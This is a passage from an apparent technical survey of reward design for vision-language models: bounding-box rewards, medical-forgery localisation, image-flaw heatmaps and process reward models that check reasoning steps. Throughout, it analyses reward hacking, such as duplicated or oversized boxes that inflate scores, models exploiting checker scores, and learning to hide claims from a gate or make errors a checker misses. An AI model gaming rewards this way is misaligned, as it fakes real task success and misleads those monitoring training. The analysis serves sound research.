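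With precision alone as the box reward, the model's accuracy on TreeBench was 7.4 points higher than without a box reward, but its average IoU was 6.6 points lower. This complicates the explanation that the model answers better because it locates objects better. However, average IoU may understate how useful this model's boxes are. If a question involves two objects and the model accurately boxes only one, the missing object lowers the average IoU, but the accurate box may still help with the answer.

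Wang and colleagues also gave the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B the correct boxes as text along with the question, and its accuracy on TreeBench rose from 37.0% to 43.7%. Training with the box reward raised accuracy by more than this. Apparently the training also taught the model to make better use of the locations it wrote down, or to read the image better in general.

The gains were also uneven. On questions that require reading text in the image, accuracy rose from 27.9% to 63.3%, although DeepEyes reached 51.5% without a reward for accurate boxes. On questions that require taking another person's viewpoint, such as which side of a cyclist a car is on, accuracy rose only from 20.0% to 22.4%. Average IoU correlated closely with accuracy on the perception questions but only weakly on the reasoning questions. After locating the cyclist and the car, the model still has to work out where the car is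 from the cyclist's viewpoint, and the box reward doesn't cover that step.

### Near-duplicate boxes

TreeVGR's precision term penalizes boxes that match no target, but it doesn't penalize multiple boxes that match the same target. If five nearly identical boxes all fit one target closely, each has an IoU near 1, and precision and recall are also near 1.

Repeating a box can even raise the reward. Suppose a photograph has two targets, and the model draws one box for each, with IoUs of 0.9 and 0.3. Recall and precision are both 0.6, so the reward is 0.6. If the model adds four copies of the better box, precision rises to (5 × 0.9 + 0.3) / 6 = 0.8 and recall stays at 0.6. The reward rises to 0.7, although the model has located neither target more accurately.

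Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *An LMM for Precisely Grounding Elements in Documents*, close this loophole by letting each box count only once. They trained PreciseDoc-Reasoner, which answers questions about papers, posters and other documents and marks the passages it relies on. For each page, a standard procedure called the Hungarian algorithm pairs predicted boxes with annotated ones so that the total IoU is as high as possible and no box belongs to two pairs. The score is then

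(share of pairs with an IoU above 0.5) − |predicted boxes − annotated boxes| / predicted boxes

If five near-identical boxes cover one target, the algorithm matches one box to the target, that match passes the threshold, and four boxes are left unmatched. The score is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. The total reward weights this box score by 0.2 and the answer by 0.8.

Pairing does not discourage extra boxes unless there is also a charge for the ones left over. When Lu and colleagues removed the second term, the model went back to writing many similar boxes, some of its responses became so long that they contained no answer, and the scores diverged sharply:

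| Training of PreciseDoc-Reasoner | IoU on TRIG | IoU on BBox-DocVQA | Correct answers on BBox-DocVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 42.9% | 48.3% | 69.0% |
| With the full box reward | 46.4% | 51.2% | 76.0% |
| Without the charge for surplus boxes | 10.5% | 72.0% | 34.6% |

Of the three models, the third has the best localization score on BBox-DocVQA and by far the worst on TRIG. TRIG compares the combined area of all predicted boxes with that of the annotated boxes, so surplus boxes lower the score. BBox-DocVQA measures only recall, which surplus boxes don't reduce. Anyone who monitored this training run with BBox-DocVQA's localization score would have seen steady improvement while the model was losing its ability to answer questions.

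The penalty is also larger for a missing box than for an extra one, because it is divided by the number of predicted boxes. Two boxes for one target score 1 − 1/2 = 0.5 if one of them is right. One correct box for two targets scores 1 − 1/1 = 0, the same as a completely wrong response. This term therefore gives a model that can find only one of two passages no incentive to mark that one.

Unlike the TreeVGR experiments, these experiments don't isolate the benefit of rewarding boxes. Accuracy rose by 7 points between imitation and the finished model, but no run used the answer reward alone for comparison. The results also show that a model can answer questions about documents very well without placing boxes well. On BBox-DocVQA, GPT-5.2 answered 91.9% of the questions correctly with an average IoU of 2.2%. An IoU that low may reflect how the model writes coordinates more than where it looked,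 but it still means that box scores can't be used in place of accuracy to compare different models.

### Penalties for size and repetition

GroundAnything, a 4-billion-parameter model built on Qwen3-4B, combines two imperfect scores with explicit penalties. Its task is localization, so the boxes are the final answer rather than an intermediate step, but the geometry is the same.

The first score, which carries 70% of the weight, measures completeness. For each annotated box, it takes the IoU of the best-overlapping predicted box, or zero if that box has the wrong label. If these values add up to *S*, with *n* predicted boxes and *m* annotated ones, the score works out at

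2*S* / (*n* + *m*)

Repeating a box lowers this score without any special rule, because extra boxes increase *n* but not *S*. With one target, five copies of a correct box earn 2 / 6 = 0.33.

However, one predicted box can count for several annotated ones, which creates a new exploit in crowded scenes. Suppose the boxes around two people are each 100 by 100 pixels and offset horizontally by 20 pixels. Two exact boxes score 4 / 4 = 1. Merging the two people into a single box halfway between them scores higher, at 2 × 1.64 / 3 = 1.09, because that box has an IoU of 0.82 with each annotated box. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a box can support several targets and that the score is therefore only a proxy for completeness.

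A second, stricter score therefore carries the remaining 30% of the weight. Half of this score depends on how many boxes pass the three thresholds, and a quarter on the IoU of the matched boxes. Smaller shares depend on whether the output has the right number of boxes, a valid format and the expected order. The score then drops by up to 0.07 for unsupported large boxes and up to 0.03 for duplicates. Tasks that involve reading text in images have a separate penalty for boxes that cover more than 80% of the image without a matching annotation.

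The effect of these small penalties depends on the rest of the group, because training divides each of the two scores by its spread within the group before adding them. If eight rollouts are otherwise equally good and one contains a duplicate box, a deduction of 0.03 is the only difference in their strict scores and has a large effect on the update. The same deduction has little effect in a group with a mixture of good and bad boxes. The published ablations examine the coordinate format, the image encoder and a stage of pretraining, so they don't show how much the penalties contribute.

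The table applies the formulas to a photograph with one target of 100 by 100 pixels. The last column is GroundAnything's completeness score before any penalty.

| Response | Recall only | TreeVGR | PreciseDoc-Reasoner | GroundAnything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One exact box | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One box of 200 by 200 around the target | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Five near-identical boxes on the target | about 1 | about 1 | about 0.2 | about 0.33 |
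| Twenty boxes, one exact and the rest elsewhere | 1 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

### Coverage in forged medical scans

All these formulas use IoU, so they already discourage oversized boxes to some extent. A reward that measures coverage, the share of the target inside the predicted box, doesn't. For the 100 by 100 target, the 200 by 200 box around it has an IoU of 0.25 but a coverage of 1.0. A box around the entire image also has a coverage of 1.0.

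Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MedForge*, nevertheless chose coverage for a model that detects tampering in medical scans. They collected 30,000 authentic chest X-rays, brain MRIs and retinal photographs, and used ten image editors to add disease to healthy scans and remove it from diseased ones. Their model, built on Qwen3-VL-8B, outputs a box around the suspicious area, explains what is wrong there, and then gives its verdict. They argue that the explanation only needs to concern the right area, and that an exact border would add nothing.

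The box reward passes the coverage *C* through an S-shaped curve:

box reward = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*C* − *τ*)))

Here *τ* is the coverage at which the reward reaches one half, and *k* sets how steeply the reward rises. With the illustrative values *τ* = 0.5 and *k* = 10, a coverage of 0.2 earns 0.05, 0.5 earns 0.5, and 0.8 earns 0.95. The curve acts as a soft threshold, so chance overlaps earn little reward and the last bit of coverage adds little more. The total reward also includes rewards for a correct verdict and for including the required parts of the explanation.

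Chen and colleagues recognized that this reward can encourage huge boxes and checked for them on 20,000 forged test scans that the model had correctly identified. The mean IoU was 0.32 and the median 0.25. IoU exceeded 0.5 on 27.2% of the scans and 0.75 on 11.7%. They conclude that reward hacking does not dominate, but concede that the design "may still admit oversized-box solutions in principle" and suggest penalizing box area.

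The forged areas average between 4% and 6% of the image, depending on the type of scan, so a model that always boxed the whole scan would have an IoU of about 0.05. The reported median of 0.25 rules that out, but the model could still be using a milder form of the exploit. It would get the same median by drawing boxes of four times the necessary area around each forgery, or by drawing boxes of the right size that miss by 60% of their width. Coverage would distinguish these cases, since it is 1.0 in the first and 0.4 in the second, but the statistics are for IoU alone.

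The box reward had little effect. Reinforcement learning produced an average IoU of 0.29 and an accuracy of 99.01% without it, and 0.31 and 99.23% with it. Before reinforcement learning began, the model had already imitated 50,000 examples with correct boxes and reached an average IoU of 0.30 and an accuracy of 98.20%. That left little room to improve the verdict, though plenty to improve the boxes.

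The most accurate model, at 99.42%, gave only a verdict, without boxes or an explanation. The boxes do seem to improve the explanations. An AI judge scored the full model's explanations 90.2 out of 100, and those of a version without boxes 53.9. The comparison somewhat favours the full model, because one of the judge's three criteria is whether the explanation matches the forgery's known location, and a model that learned to write boxes has practised locating forgeries.

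### Heatmaps of flaws in generated images

In MedForge, the correct region has a definite boundary because an editor changed only some pixels. Flaws in an AI-generated picture have vaguer boundaries, since one viewer may object to a hand and another to the whole arm. *ImageDoctor* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares boxes with heatmaps whose intensity at each pixel reflects how strongly human annotators marked that pixel as flawed.

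ImageDoctor, built on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, evaluates a generated image against its prompt. It first draws boxes around possible flaws, then discusses them, and finally scores the image on plausibility, agreement with the prompt, aesthetics and overall quality. It also produces two heatmaps, one for unrealistic details and one for parts that don't match the prompt.

The reward for the boxes has three components. Completeness is the share of the heatmap's total intensity that falls inside the boxes. Compactness is the average intensity inside each box, averaged over the boxes. Uniqueness is a penalty for large overlaps between boxes. Each component prevents an exploit that the other two would allow. If the flaw is a uniformly marked patch of 100 by 100 pixels, a 200 by 200 box containing it has perfect completeness but a compactness of only 0.25. A 20 by 20 box inside the patch has perfect compactness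 but a completeness of only 0.04. Five copies of a box that fits the patch exactly have perfect completeness and compactness, and lose points only on uniqueness.

Compactness can also discourage a model from reporting fainter flaws when flaws differ in severity. Suppose an image has two flaws of equal size, one with an intensity of 1 and the other with 0.3. A model that boxes only the first has a completeness of 1 / 1.3 = 0.77 and a compactness of 1. If it also boxes the second, completeness rises to 1 but compactness falls to 0.65. If the two components counted equally, the model would earn a higher reward by leaving out the fainter flaw.

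Two further rewards for the final output compare the four scores with the human ratings and the predicted heatmaps with the annotated ones, pixel by pixel. ImageDoctor's scores had an average correlation of 0.741 with the human ratings, compared with 0.586 for the best earlier method. Most of this gain came from imitation, after which the correlation was already 0.720. Guo and colleagues report that removing the reward for the boxes worsened both the scores and the heatmap of unrealistic details.

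They also tested a version of the model that doesn't draw boxes. After imitation, its scores were slightly less accurate, and the correlation between its heatmaps of mismatched parts and the human ones was 0.160, compared with 0.224 with boxes. A version that drew boxes but skipped the discussion lost more accuracy in its scores, which fell from 0.720 to 0.708. In this task, locating the flaws mainly helps the model map them, and reasoning about them matters more for the scores, though both effects on the scores are small.

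### What region labels cost

The work of marking regions in images varies widely, and TreeBench is at the labor-intensive end. Eight specialists started with 1,000 photographs, rejected 353 as unsuitable, and chose or wrote a question for each of the others. They then checked the results again, which left 405 questions. For ImageDoctor's training data, 27 annotators produced heatmaps and scores for about 18,000 pictures.

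Researchers usually build training sets without new manual annotation. TreeVGR's 37,000 training questions all draw on existing datasets. Of these, 30,000 are questions from V*'s 191,000-question training set that were hard for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The other 7,000 are counting questions created from drone photographs in which the objects already had boxes. Reusing annotations is cheap, but it limits training to what earlier projects labeled.

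Researchers can also get labels without manual annotation when they make the images themselves. Chen and colleagues had both the original and the forged version of each scan, so a program could find the altered area by subtracting one from the other. Lu and colleagues used generated documents to teach their model basic localization. For printed documents, they added a command to the typesetting program that records where each marked phrase appears on the page. For handwritten forms, they pasted in phrases assembled from scanned letters and digits and recorded each phrase's position. The coordinates are exact, but the documents are mostly CVs and forms that the researchers designed. For the later reinforcement learning, they used existing datasets.

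Other models can also do the labelling. Yu and colleagues combined the outputs of several specialized models, checked them against each other, and trained a new model on the accepted labels to propose more. If no model finds a car in a picture, there may be no car, or they may all have missed it, so the pipeline accepts "no car" as a label only after a separate check. Otherwise, the reward would penalize the model being trained for finding a car that the labelling models had missed.

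GroundAnything can also learn to point, which requires only a single location as the annotation and may be enough for some tasks. On a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 positions, a point that is 75 units off earns a similarity of 0.61, and one more than 200 units off earns nothing. Marking a point takes less effort than drawing a box, and the model can't exploit the reward by changing the size of its prediction. However, a point can't show whether the model distinguished the helmet from the head beneath it.

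### Judgements without a single correct region

More annotation cannot help if the question has no single correct region. Even in the helmet example, an annotator could reasonably mark the worker, the head or the helmet. All three regions contain the evidence, but a box around the helmet has an IoU close to 0 with a box around the worker, so a model that sensibly chose one would be scored as wrong if the annotator had marked the other.

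The same problem comes up constantly with documents, because the evidence for an answer can be a number, the line containing it or the entire table. Lu and colleagues state in the prompt whether the boxes should enclose words or larger elements. Yu and colleagues compare the model's reading of text with both word-level and line-level annotations and give more weight to whichever fits better. Neither solution covers a report that gives the same number in a paragraph and again in a chart. If the annotator marked the paragraph, a model that relies on the chart gets no reward for that evidence, even though it is good evidence.

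When an answer depends on something being absent, a small box can't always contain the evidence. The model can show that a worker is not wearing a helmet by pointing to a bare head. But it has to check every head to answer that nobody on the site is without a helmet, and the whole room to answer that there is no fire extinguisher in it. The only box that contains all the evidence is then the whole image, which the penalties for oversized boxes discourage. Similarly, an authentic scan in MedForge has no altered area to find, so the model writes a special marker instead of a box, and its output doesn't show whether it examined the scan before declaring it genuine.

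Other judgements concern the picture as a whole. ImageDoctor gives four scores but only two heatmaps, because annotators marked only unrealistic details and mismatches with the prompt. Aesthetic flaws such as an unbalanced composition or dull colours have no specific location to mark. For aesthetics, the model is directly rewarded only for giving a score close to the human rating.

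## Process reward models that check each step

When nobody has marked the relevant image regions, or a question has no single correct region, a process reward model can check the written reasoning steps instead. It can judge statements that no bounding box captures, such as "everyone on the site is wearing a helmet". But it has to learn from labelled steps, and human labels are expensive, so most researchers generate them automatically. How they do this determines whether the model learns to recognize steps that are true or steps that merely help reach the correct answer.

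### Labelling a step by where it leads

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *VisualPRM*, trained a checker with 8 billion parameters without any human step labels. They used questions that came with a known final answer. Models from InternVL2.5, an open vision-language family, wrote four solutions to each question, with at most 12 steps per solution. To label a step, a model continued the solution from that point 16 times, and a program counted the successes:

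step score = continuations that reach the right answer / 16

A step counts as correct if even one continuation succeeds. This produced labels for about 2 million steps in 400,000 solutions, with only about 10% of the steps labeled incorrect. The checker, VisualPRM, learned to predict these labels. It outputs a plus or a minus for each step, and the probability of a plus is the step's score. A solution's score is the average of its step scores.

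The count measures how useful a step is for reaching the answer, not whether the step is true of the image. Suppose the worker in the helmet photograph is wearing a red helmet, and the model writes that the helmet is yellow. Nearly every continuation will still correctly answer yes, so the false step scores close to 1.

Lucky guesses also cause false steps to be labelled as correct. Suppose a false step leaves the model guessing at random among four options in each of 16 continuations. The chance that all 16 guesses are wrong is 0.75¹⁶, or 1%, so the step would still be labelled as correct 99% of the time. A false step gets a negative label only if it consistently leads the continuations to a wrong answer.

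Accurate steps can also score badly. In one published example, the question asks for the date mentioned in a letter, which contains the note "(11/20)". The step that quotes this date scores 9 out of 16, but the next step, which gives 11/20 as the final answer, scores 0. The date matches the image, so presumably the reference answer has a different form or refers to another date. The opening steps only announce a plan, so their scores of 1 to 3 out of 16 reflect how often the model solves this question at all.

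A stricter threshold would remove some of the lucky labels, but it would also mark more correct steps on hard questions as wrong. When Wang and colleagues required more than a quarter of the continuations to succeed, the checker's agreement with human labels fell from 62.0 to 60.2 on a scale of 0 to 100. When they labelled each step by whether it raised the success rate over the previous step, agreement fell to 55.0, which they attribute to noisy labels. Sixteen samples are very few for this purpose. At a true success rate of 50%, each estimate has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points, and the difference between two estimates has a standard error of about 18 points.

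The same counts can be used directly as rewards during training, without a trained checker. This requires about 90 continuations for a typical solution of five or six steps, whereas VisualPRM scores all the steps in a single pass.

### Agreement with human labels

Wang and colleagues built VisualProcessBench to test such checkers. It contains 2,866 solutions to questions in mathematics and university subjects, written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two open models. Thirteen people labelled all 26,950 steps, marking 16,585 as correct, 7,691 as incorrect and 2,674 as neutral, which means the step contains no reasoning or adds nothing new. They finished in three days, labelling about 690 steps per person per day. The researchers reviewed about a tenth of the solutions, but at that speed some labels are probably wrong.

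The test uses macro F1, the average of an F1 score for correct steps and one for incorrect steps. The F1 for incorrect steps combines the share of flagged steps that are incorrect with the share of incorrect steps that the checker flags, and the F1 for correct steps is calculated the same way. A checker that called every step correct would therefore have a macro F1 of only 41, even though it would be right about 68% of the non-neutral steps. Many general models come close to calling every step correct. InternVL2.5-8B had an F1 of 76.8 for correct steps but only 19.2 for incorrect ones, so its macro F1 was 48.0, slightly below the 50 that Wang and colleagues give for random guessing.

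Chen, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *VRPRM*, provide the most recent comparison:

| Checker | Type | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| VRPRM | trained checker, 8 billion parameters | 69.2 |
| EVPV-PRM | trained checker, 7 billion parameters | 67.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | general model | 67.1 |
| Athena-PRM | trained checker | 65.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision | general model | 62.8 |
| VisualPRM | trained checker, 8 billion parameters | 62.2 |
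| GPT-4o | general model | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | general model | 58.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | general model from which VRPRM started | 42.5 |

Differences of a few points between general models mean little, because scores depend on the prompt and setup. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, for example, scored 60.5 in the original test but 57.2 in this one. All the general models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't show how well current commercial models would do.

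A checker that scores near 70 can still make many mistakes. For example, it would reach that score by catching 60% of the incorrect steps and wrongly flagging 20% of the correct ones. Because correct steps are more common, about 42% of its flags would then fall on correct steps, and a training method that penalized every flagged step would penalize those too.

### Making the checker reason first

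VisualPRM judges each step immediately, whereas VRPRM first writes a short analysis of the whole solution. The analysis covers the visual evidence, how the steps depend on each other, and where the first serious error occurs. VRPRM then outputs one token for each step in order, 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. Because it writes the analysis only once, it doesn't have to reason again at every step.

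Chen and colleagues took their labels from VisualPRM's data but kept only the clear cases. A step counted as incorrect if at most 2 of the 16 continuations succeeded, and as correct if at least 12 did. Kimi-K2.6, a larger model, then analysed the solutions, and the researchers kept only the analyses whose verdicts matched every clear label. This left 1,378 solutions with analyses for the checker to imitate.

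They then improved the checker with a GRPO-style method on 40,000 further solutions that had no written analyses. The checker sampled 16 evaluations per solution, and 92% of the reward depended on how well its verdicts matched the labels. The rest depended on the format and on keeping the analysis to a moderate length. Omitting verdicts on difficult steps lowered the reward.

| Training of VRPRM | With analysis | Without analysis |
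|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 66.8 | 61.6 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 69.2 | 65.5 |

The analysis therefore raised macro F1 by 4 to 5 points. It also increased the checker's time per solution from 0.55 to 2.1 seconds. The extra time adds up in training, where one update can involve hundreds of responses.

Chen and colleagues also continued the imitation stage on the 40,000 solutions instead of using reinforcement learning, and the score dropped to 61.2. They conclude that the improvement came from the reinforcement learning objective and not from the additional labels. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because this version was trained to give verdicts without writing an analysis, which may have made it worse at analysing.

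Even when the model reasons before judging, the labels still measure whether a step is useful, not whether it is true. If Kimi correctly marked a false but harmless description as false, its verdict would conflict with the label, and the researchers' filter would reject the analysis. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody verified the training labels by hand. VRPRM's high agreement with human labels suggests that usefulness and truth often coincide in mathematics, where misreading a length usually makes the answer wrong. They may coincide less often in questions about photographs, where a model can describe a helmet's colour wrongly and still answer correctly.

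### Separating an unreliable premise from a wrong step

A low score from VisualPRM does not show whether a step misreads the image or reads it correctly and draws a false conclusion. Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding the Score*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the incorrect steps in VisualProcessBench and corrected some of its verdicts by hand. Misreading the image was the most common cause of error. In one of their examples, VisualPRM rewards a fluent step about a cylindrical hole that isn't in the figure.

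Their method, Explicit Visual Premise Verification (EVPV), checks the visual claims separately from the steps:

1. The model solving the problem attaches to each step the visual fact it relies on, such as "the radius is 2", or states that it relies on none.
2. A second model, fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, examines the image and lists the measurements, relations and parts it finds.
3. A program compares each claim with this list and gives it a support score from 0 to 1. A number has to be within 15% of the listed value. A claim with no match in the list gets 0, and one that the program can't interpret gets 0.5.
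4. The geometric mean of the support scores is the reliability *r* of the whole response.
5. A step checker, EVPV-PRM, gives each step a base reward from −1 to 1. For steps that rely on the image, EVPV multiplies this reward by a gate:

gate = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*r* − 0.5)))

Suppose a response makes four visual claims. If each has a support score of 0.9, then *r* is 0.9 and the gate is 0.98, so the rewards hardly change. If one of the claims has no support, *r* drops to about 0.03 (a tiny constant keeps it above zero) and the gate drops to 0.01. Step rewards of +0.8 and −0.8 then become +0.01 and −0.01.

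A single unsupported claim therefore cancels the scores of all four steps, even if the other three are right. Wang and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest calculating reliability separately for each step. The gate also treats an unsupported claim as doubtful, not as wrong. This protects true claims that are missing from the list, but it also removes any penalty the checker correctly gave a false claim.

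The lists will sometimes omit true claims. When annotators compared the lists with the images for 534 questions, 82% of the listed facts were right, and the lists contained 91.5% of the facts needed for the solutions. If omissions are independent and a response correctly states four necessary facts, there is a 30% chance that at least one of them is missing from the list.

EVPV can also be attached to a general model that acts as the checker. On VisualProcessBench, this raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's macro F1 from 67.1 to 68.6 and Qwen3-VL-235B's from 58.5 to 65.5. The gate can't be responsible for these gains, because a step counts as correct if its reward is positive, and the gate only multiplies rewards by a positive number, which doesn't change their sign. The models also received the list of facts as additional evidence, so the gains suggest that a separate reading of the image helps a checker,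 but they don't show whether the gate helps.

The ablations of EVPV-PRM also show how strongly the checker depends on the list:

| Evidence given to the checker | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Image and list of facts | 67.5 |
| Image and a caption instead of the list | 63.4 |
| Image only | 62.1 |
| Image and a list with scrambled facts | 59.8 |
| List only | 54.9 |
| Neither image nor list | 48.2 |
| Image and a list with facts removed | 35.8 |

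Without the list, EVPV-PRM does no better than VisualPRM. It does worse with scrambled facts than with no list, so the checker relies on the list even when it conflicts with the image. The last result is surprisingly far below the score with no list, possibly because the checker treats anything missing from an incomplete list as false and so rejects many true steps.

The method also relies on the solving model to declare its own visual claims. In an audit of 1,780 steps, models failed to do so in 5.9% of the steps that needed the image, with a rate of 10.6% for InternVL2.5-8B and 1.2% for the larger InternVL2.5-38B. However, these models had not been trained to raise their EVPV score. A model trained to do so could learn to declare fewer claims, since steps without a claim bypass the gate.

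### Choosing among finished answers

The benefits shown so far for VisualPRM, VRPRM and EVPV come from reranking. A model writes several solutions to a question, usually eight, and the checker picks the one with the highest score without changing the model.

Much of the benefit comes from generating several solutions rather than from the checker. Across seven benchmarks, InternVL2.5-8B answered 32.8% of questions correctly with one attempt and 41.2% when VisualPRM chose among eight. Taking the most common of the eight answers gave 38.8%, and using a checker trained to score only whole solutions gave 39.7%. Scoring individual steps therefore beat majority voting by 2.4 percentage points and whole-solution scoring by 1.5. With 128 solutions, those leads grew to 3.1 and 4.3 points.

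The next table shows how well three checkers agree with human labels and how much each helps InternVL2.5-8B choose among eight solutions. The accuracies are averages over the same six benchmarks, but the VRPRM and EVPV results come from separate experiments.

| Checker | Macro F1 on VisualProcessBench | Accuracy with one attempt | Accuracy with the checker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualPRM | 62.2 | 36.9% | 43.0% |
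| EVPV-PRM | 67.5 | 36.7% | 46.4% |
| VRPRM | 69.2 | 36.9% | 58.7% |

VRPRM's macro F1 is less than 2 points above EVPV-PRM's, but its choices are correct 12 percentage points more often. Agreement with human labels is therefore a poor guide to how much a checker helps, at least across different setups. EVPV-PRM's advantage over VisualPRM is uneven. In the EVPV paper's own comparison, InternVL2.5-8B answered 29.5% of questions in the vision-only version of MathVerse correctly with EVPV-PRM and 35.8% with VisualPRM, even though checking visual premises should be especially useful when the entire question is in the image.

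General models without special training seem to check text better than images. In *VILBENCH*, Tu, Feng and colleagues (2025) had seven such models choose among GPT-4o's solutions to MathVerse questions. Scoring the steps raised accuracy from 58.9% to 62.0% when the text carried most of the information, but lowered it from 51.0% to 48.9% when the image did. Scoring only the final output had almost the same effects. The models that answered questions best were not the best at checking steps, although this comparison covers only five models.

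Tu and colleagues then assembled ViLBench, a set of 600 difficult questions from five existing benchmarks. It scores a checker on whether the checker picks a solution with the right answer, and has no human labels for individual steps. On its own, GPT-4o answered 27.3% of the questions correctly. The researchers selected questions on which scoring steps had worked better than scoring outcomes, so ViLBench cannot show that step scores are better in general. On the full benchmarks, outcome scoring was ahead on four of the five, by an average of 0.3 percentage points. Step scoring was ahead by 1.7 points on the fifth, RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs.

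On ViLBench, the average accuracy over four solving models was 31.5% with the researchers' own 3-billion-parameter checker and 30.2% with the same model before training. URSA, a larger checker trained on over ten times as many examples from mathematics, reached 30.6%. Choosing from more solutions did not always raise accuracy. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the checker, accuracy fell from 29.0% to 26.7% when the number of solutions rose from 8 to 16. A larger selection is more likely to include a wrong solution that the checker scores highly.

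Training makes this problem worse because the model adapts to the scores. If the checker misses a certain kind of false claim, reranking doesn't change how often the model makes it, but training can teach the model to make it more often. Models trained with URSA's scores did learn to exploit them. A checker that works well for reranking may therefore not work as a source of rewards.

### Penalizing false claims with Perceval

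Min and colleagues used their checker, Perceval, during training. To train Perceval itself, they took most of the questions from visual search datasets, in which a model has to find a small object in a large picture, and added some mathematics and general questions. Qwen2.5-VL models wrote three responses to each question. Gemini 2.5 Pro then compared the claims in each response with the image and identified the false ones. The researchers trained versions of Perceval with 3 and 7 billion parameters to imitate these checks.

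These labels record whether a claim is true, regardless of whether it is useful. If a model calls a red helmet yellow, Perceval should flag the claim even if the model's answer is right. But the standard of truth is Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgement, and Min and colleagues don't report how often Perceval's judgements match people's.

Perceval first compares the claims in a response with the image one by one. Then it either states that the response is correct or lists the false claims, copied word for word. A program searches the response for these exact words and marks their tokens. Each flagged token gets a new advantage:

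new advantage = *A* − *α* × |*A*|

*A* is the response's normal GRPO advantage, and *α*, from 0 to 1, sets the strength of the penalty. All other tokens keep the advantage *A*. With *α* = 0.5, an advantage of +1.2 becomes 1.2 − 0.6 = +0.6, and one of −0.8 becomes −0.8 − 0.4 = −1.2. If the model describes the red helmet as yellow but gives the right answer, training reinforces the false description half as strongly as the rest of the response. If the answer is wrong, training discourages the false description one and a half times as strongly as the rest.

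In a rewarded response, the new advantage of a false claim is *A* × (1 − *α*), which is never below zero because *α* is at most 1. Training can therefore reinforce the claim less, or ignore it if *α* is 1, but can't discourage it. Min and colleagues used *α* = 0.1 in their main experiments, so a false claim in a correct response kept 90% of its reinforcement.

The penalty is also proportional to |*A*|, so both are zero when all the rollouts in a group get the same reward, even if most of them describe the wrong colour. This is most likely on easy questions, where the model can answer correctly despite a false description.

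Across a whole group, the rule can still make a false claim less likely. Suppose half the rollouts are correct, with an advantage of +1, and half are wrong, with an advantage of −1. If a false claim is equally common in both halves, the outcome reward has no overall effect on it. With *α* = 0.1, the advantages of the claim's tokens become +0.9 and −1.1, so training makes the claim less likely. The claim becomes more likely only if it is more than 1.1 / 0.9, or about 1.22, times as common in correct rollouts as in wrong ones. With *α* = 0.5, the threshold is 3 times.

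### Results against plain GRPO

Min and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 7B with plain GRPO and with Perceval's penalties. The checker was the same size as the model being trained. The training questions covered perception and other tasks, such as mathematics, but Perceval checked only responses to perception questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Benchmark | 3B, plain GRPO | 3B, with Perceval | 7B, plain GRPO | 7B, with Perceval |
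|---|---|---|---|---|
| V*, object attributes | 86.95 | 90.43 | 85.22 | 86.09 |
| V*, relative positions | 69.73 | 72.37 | 82.89 | 86.84 |
| BLINK | 49.13 | 48.75 | 53.55 | 54.49 |
| MMStar | 55.3 | 55.8 | 62.0 | 63.8 |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite | 46.8 | 47.6 | 49.5 | 50.0 |
| RealWorldQA | 62.1 | 64.9 | 66.4 | 67.4 |
| MathVision | 23.36 | 26.32 | 27.96 | 30.92 |
| MathVista | 65.1 | 65.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
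| ChartQA | 83.32 | 86.48 | 85.16 | 84.44 |

Nearly all the scores rose. The exceptions include BLINK for the 3B model and ChartQA for the 7B model. Min and colleagues describe the 3B model's rise from 86.95% to 90.43% on V* as an improvement on position questions, but their table lists it under attributes. The percentages fit 115 attribute questions, on which the number of correct answers rose from 100 to 104, and 76 position questions, on which it rose from 53 to 55. In total, the 3B model answered six more V* questions correctly, about the same gain as TreeVGR and ViRL made there by rewarding accurate boxes and zooms. The 7B model answered four more correctly.

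Min and colleagues attribute the gains in mathematics to better perception, since Perceval never checked the mathematical training responses. This is plausible, because a model has to read a diagram before it can calculate with it. But if the test used a 304-problem subset of MathVision, as the percentages suggest, each model solved about nine more problems. Without margins of error or repeated runs, it is hard to tell how much of these small gains is due to chance.

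The results also depend on the strength of the penalty, which Min and colleagues varied for the 3B model:

| Benchmark | *α* = 0 (plain GRPO) | *α* = 0.03 | *α* = 0.1 | *α* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* | 80.1 | 81.7 | 83.3 | 78.5 |
| RealWorldQA | 62.2 | 63.1 | 64.9 | 61.8 |
| MathVision | 23.4 | 22.7 | 26.3 | 22.0 |
| ChartQA | 83.3 | 84.4 | 85.0 | 84.6 |

With *α* set to 0.3, the model did worse than with plain GRPO on three of the four benchmarks. A larger *α* should discourage false claims more strongly, but the checker's imprecision limits how large it can be. Min and colleagues suggest that the penalty also applies to harmless words in flagged passages, such as articles and prepositions. Penalizing true claims that Perceval wrongly flags would have the same effect. The researchers chose 0.1 because it did best on these four benchmarks, which also appear in the main comparison,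 so that comparison probably slightly overstates Perceval's benefit.

During training, the share of responses that Perceval flagged fell at first and then levelled off. Min and colleagues take this as evidence against reward hacking, arguing that the share would have kept falling if the model had been learning to deceive the checker. But the share could also fall and then level off if the model learned to make false claims that Perceval doesn't detect. Checking whether this happened would require people or an independent checker to examine the responses, because the flags come from Perceval itself.

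Perceval can also correct responses after training. When it flags a claim, a program cuts the response off just before that claim and lets the model continue. This repeats until Perceval finds no more errors or the process reaches a set limit. With up to 16 rounds, the 3B model trained with Perceval improved from 83.25% to 89.53% on V*, compared with 85.86% for a majority vote among 16 responses. The model answered 12 more questions correctly with these repairs, twice the gain from the penalties in training, but the repairs require running Perceval every time someone uses the model.

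### Choosing training examples with a checker

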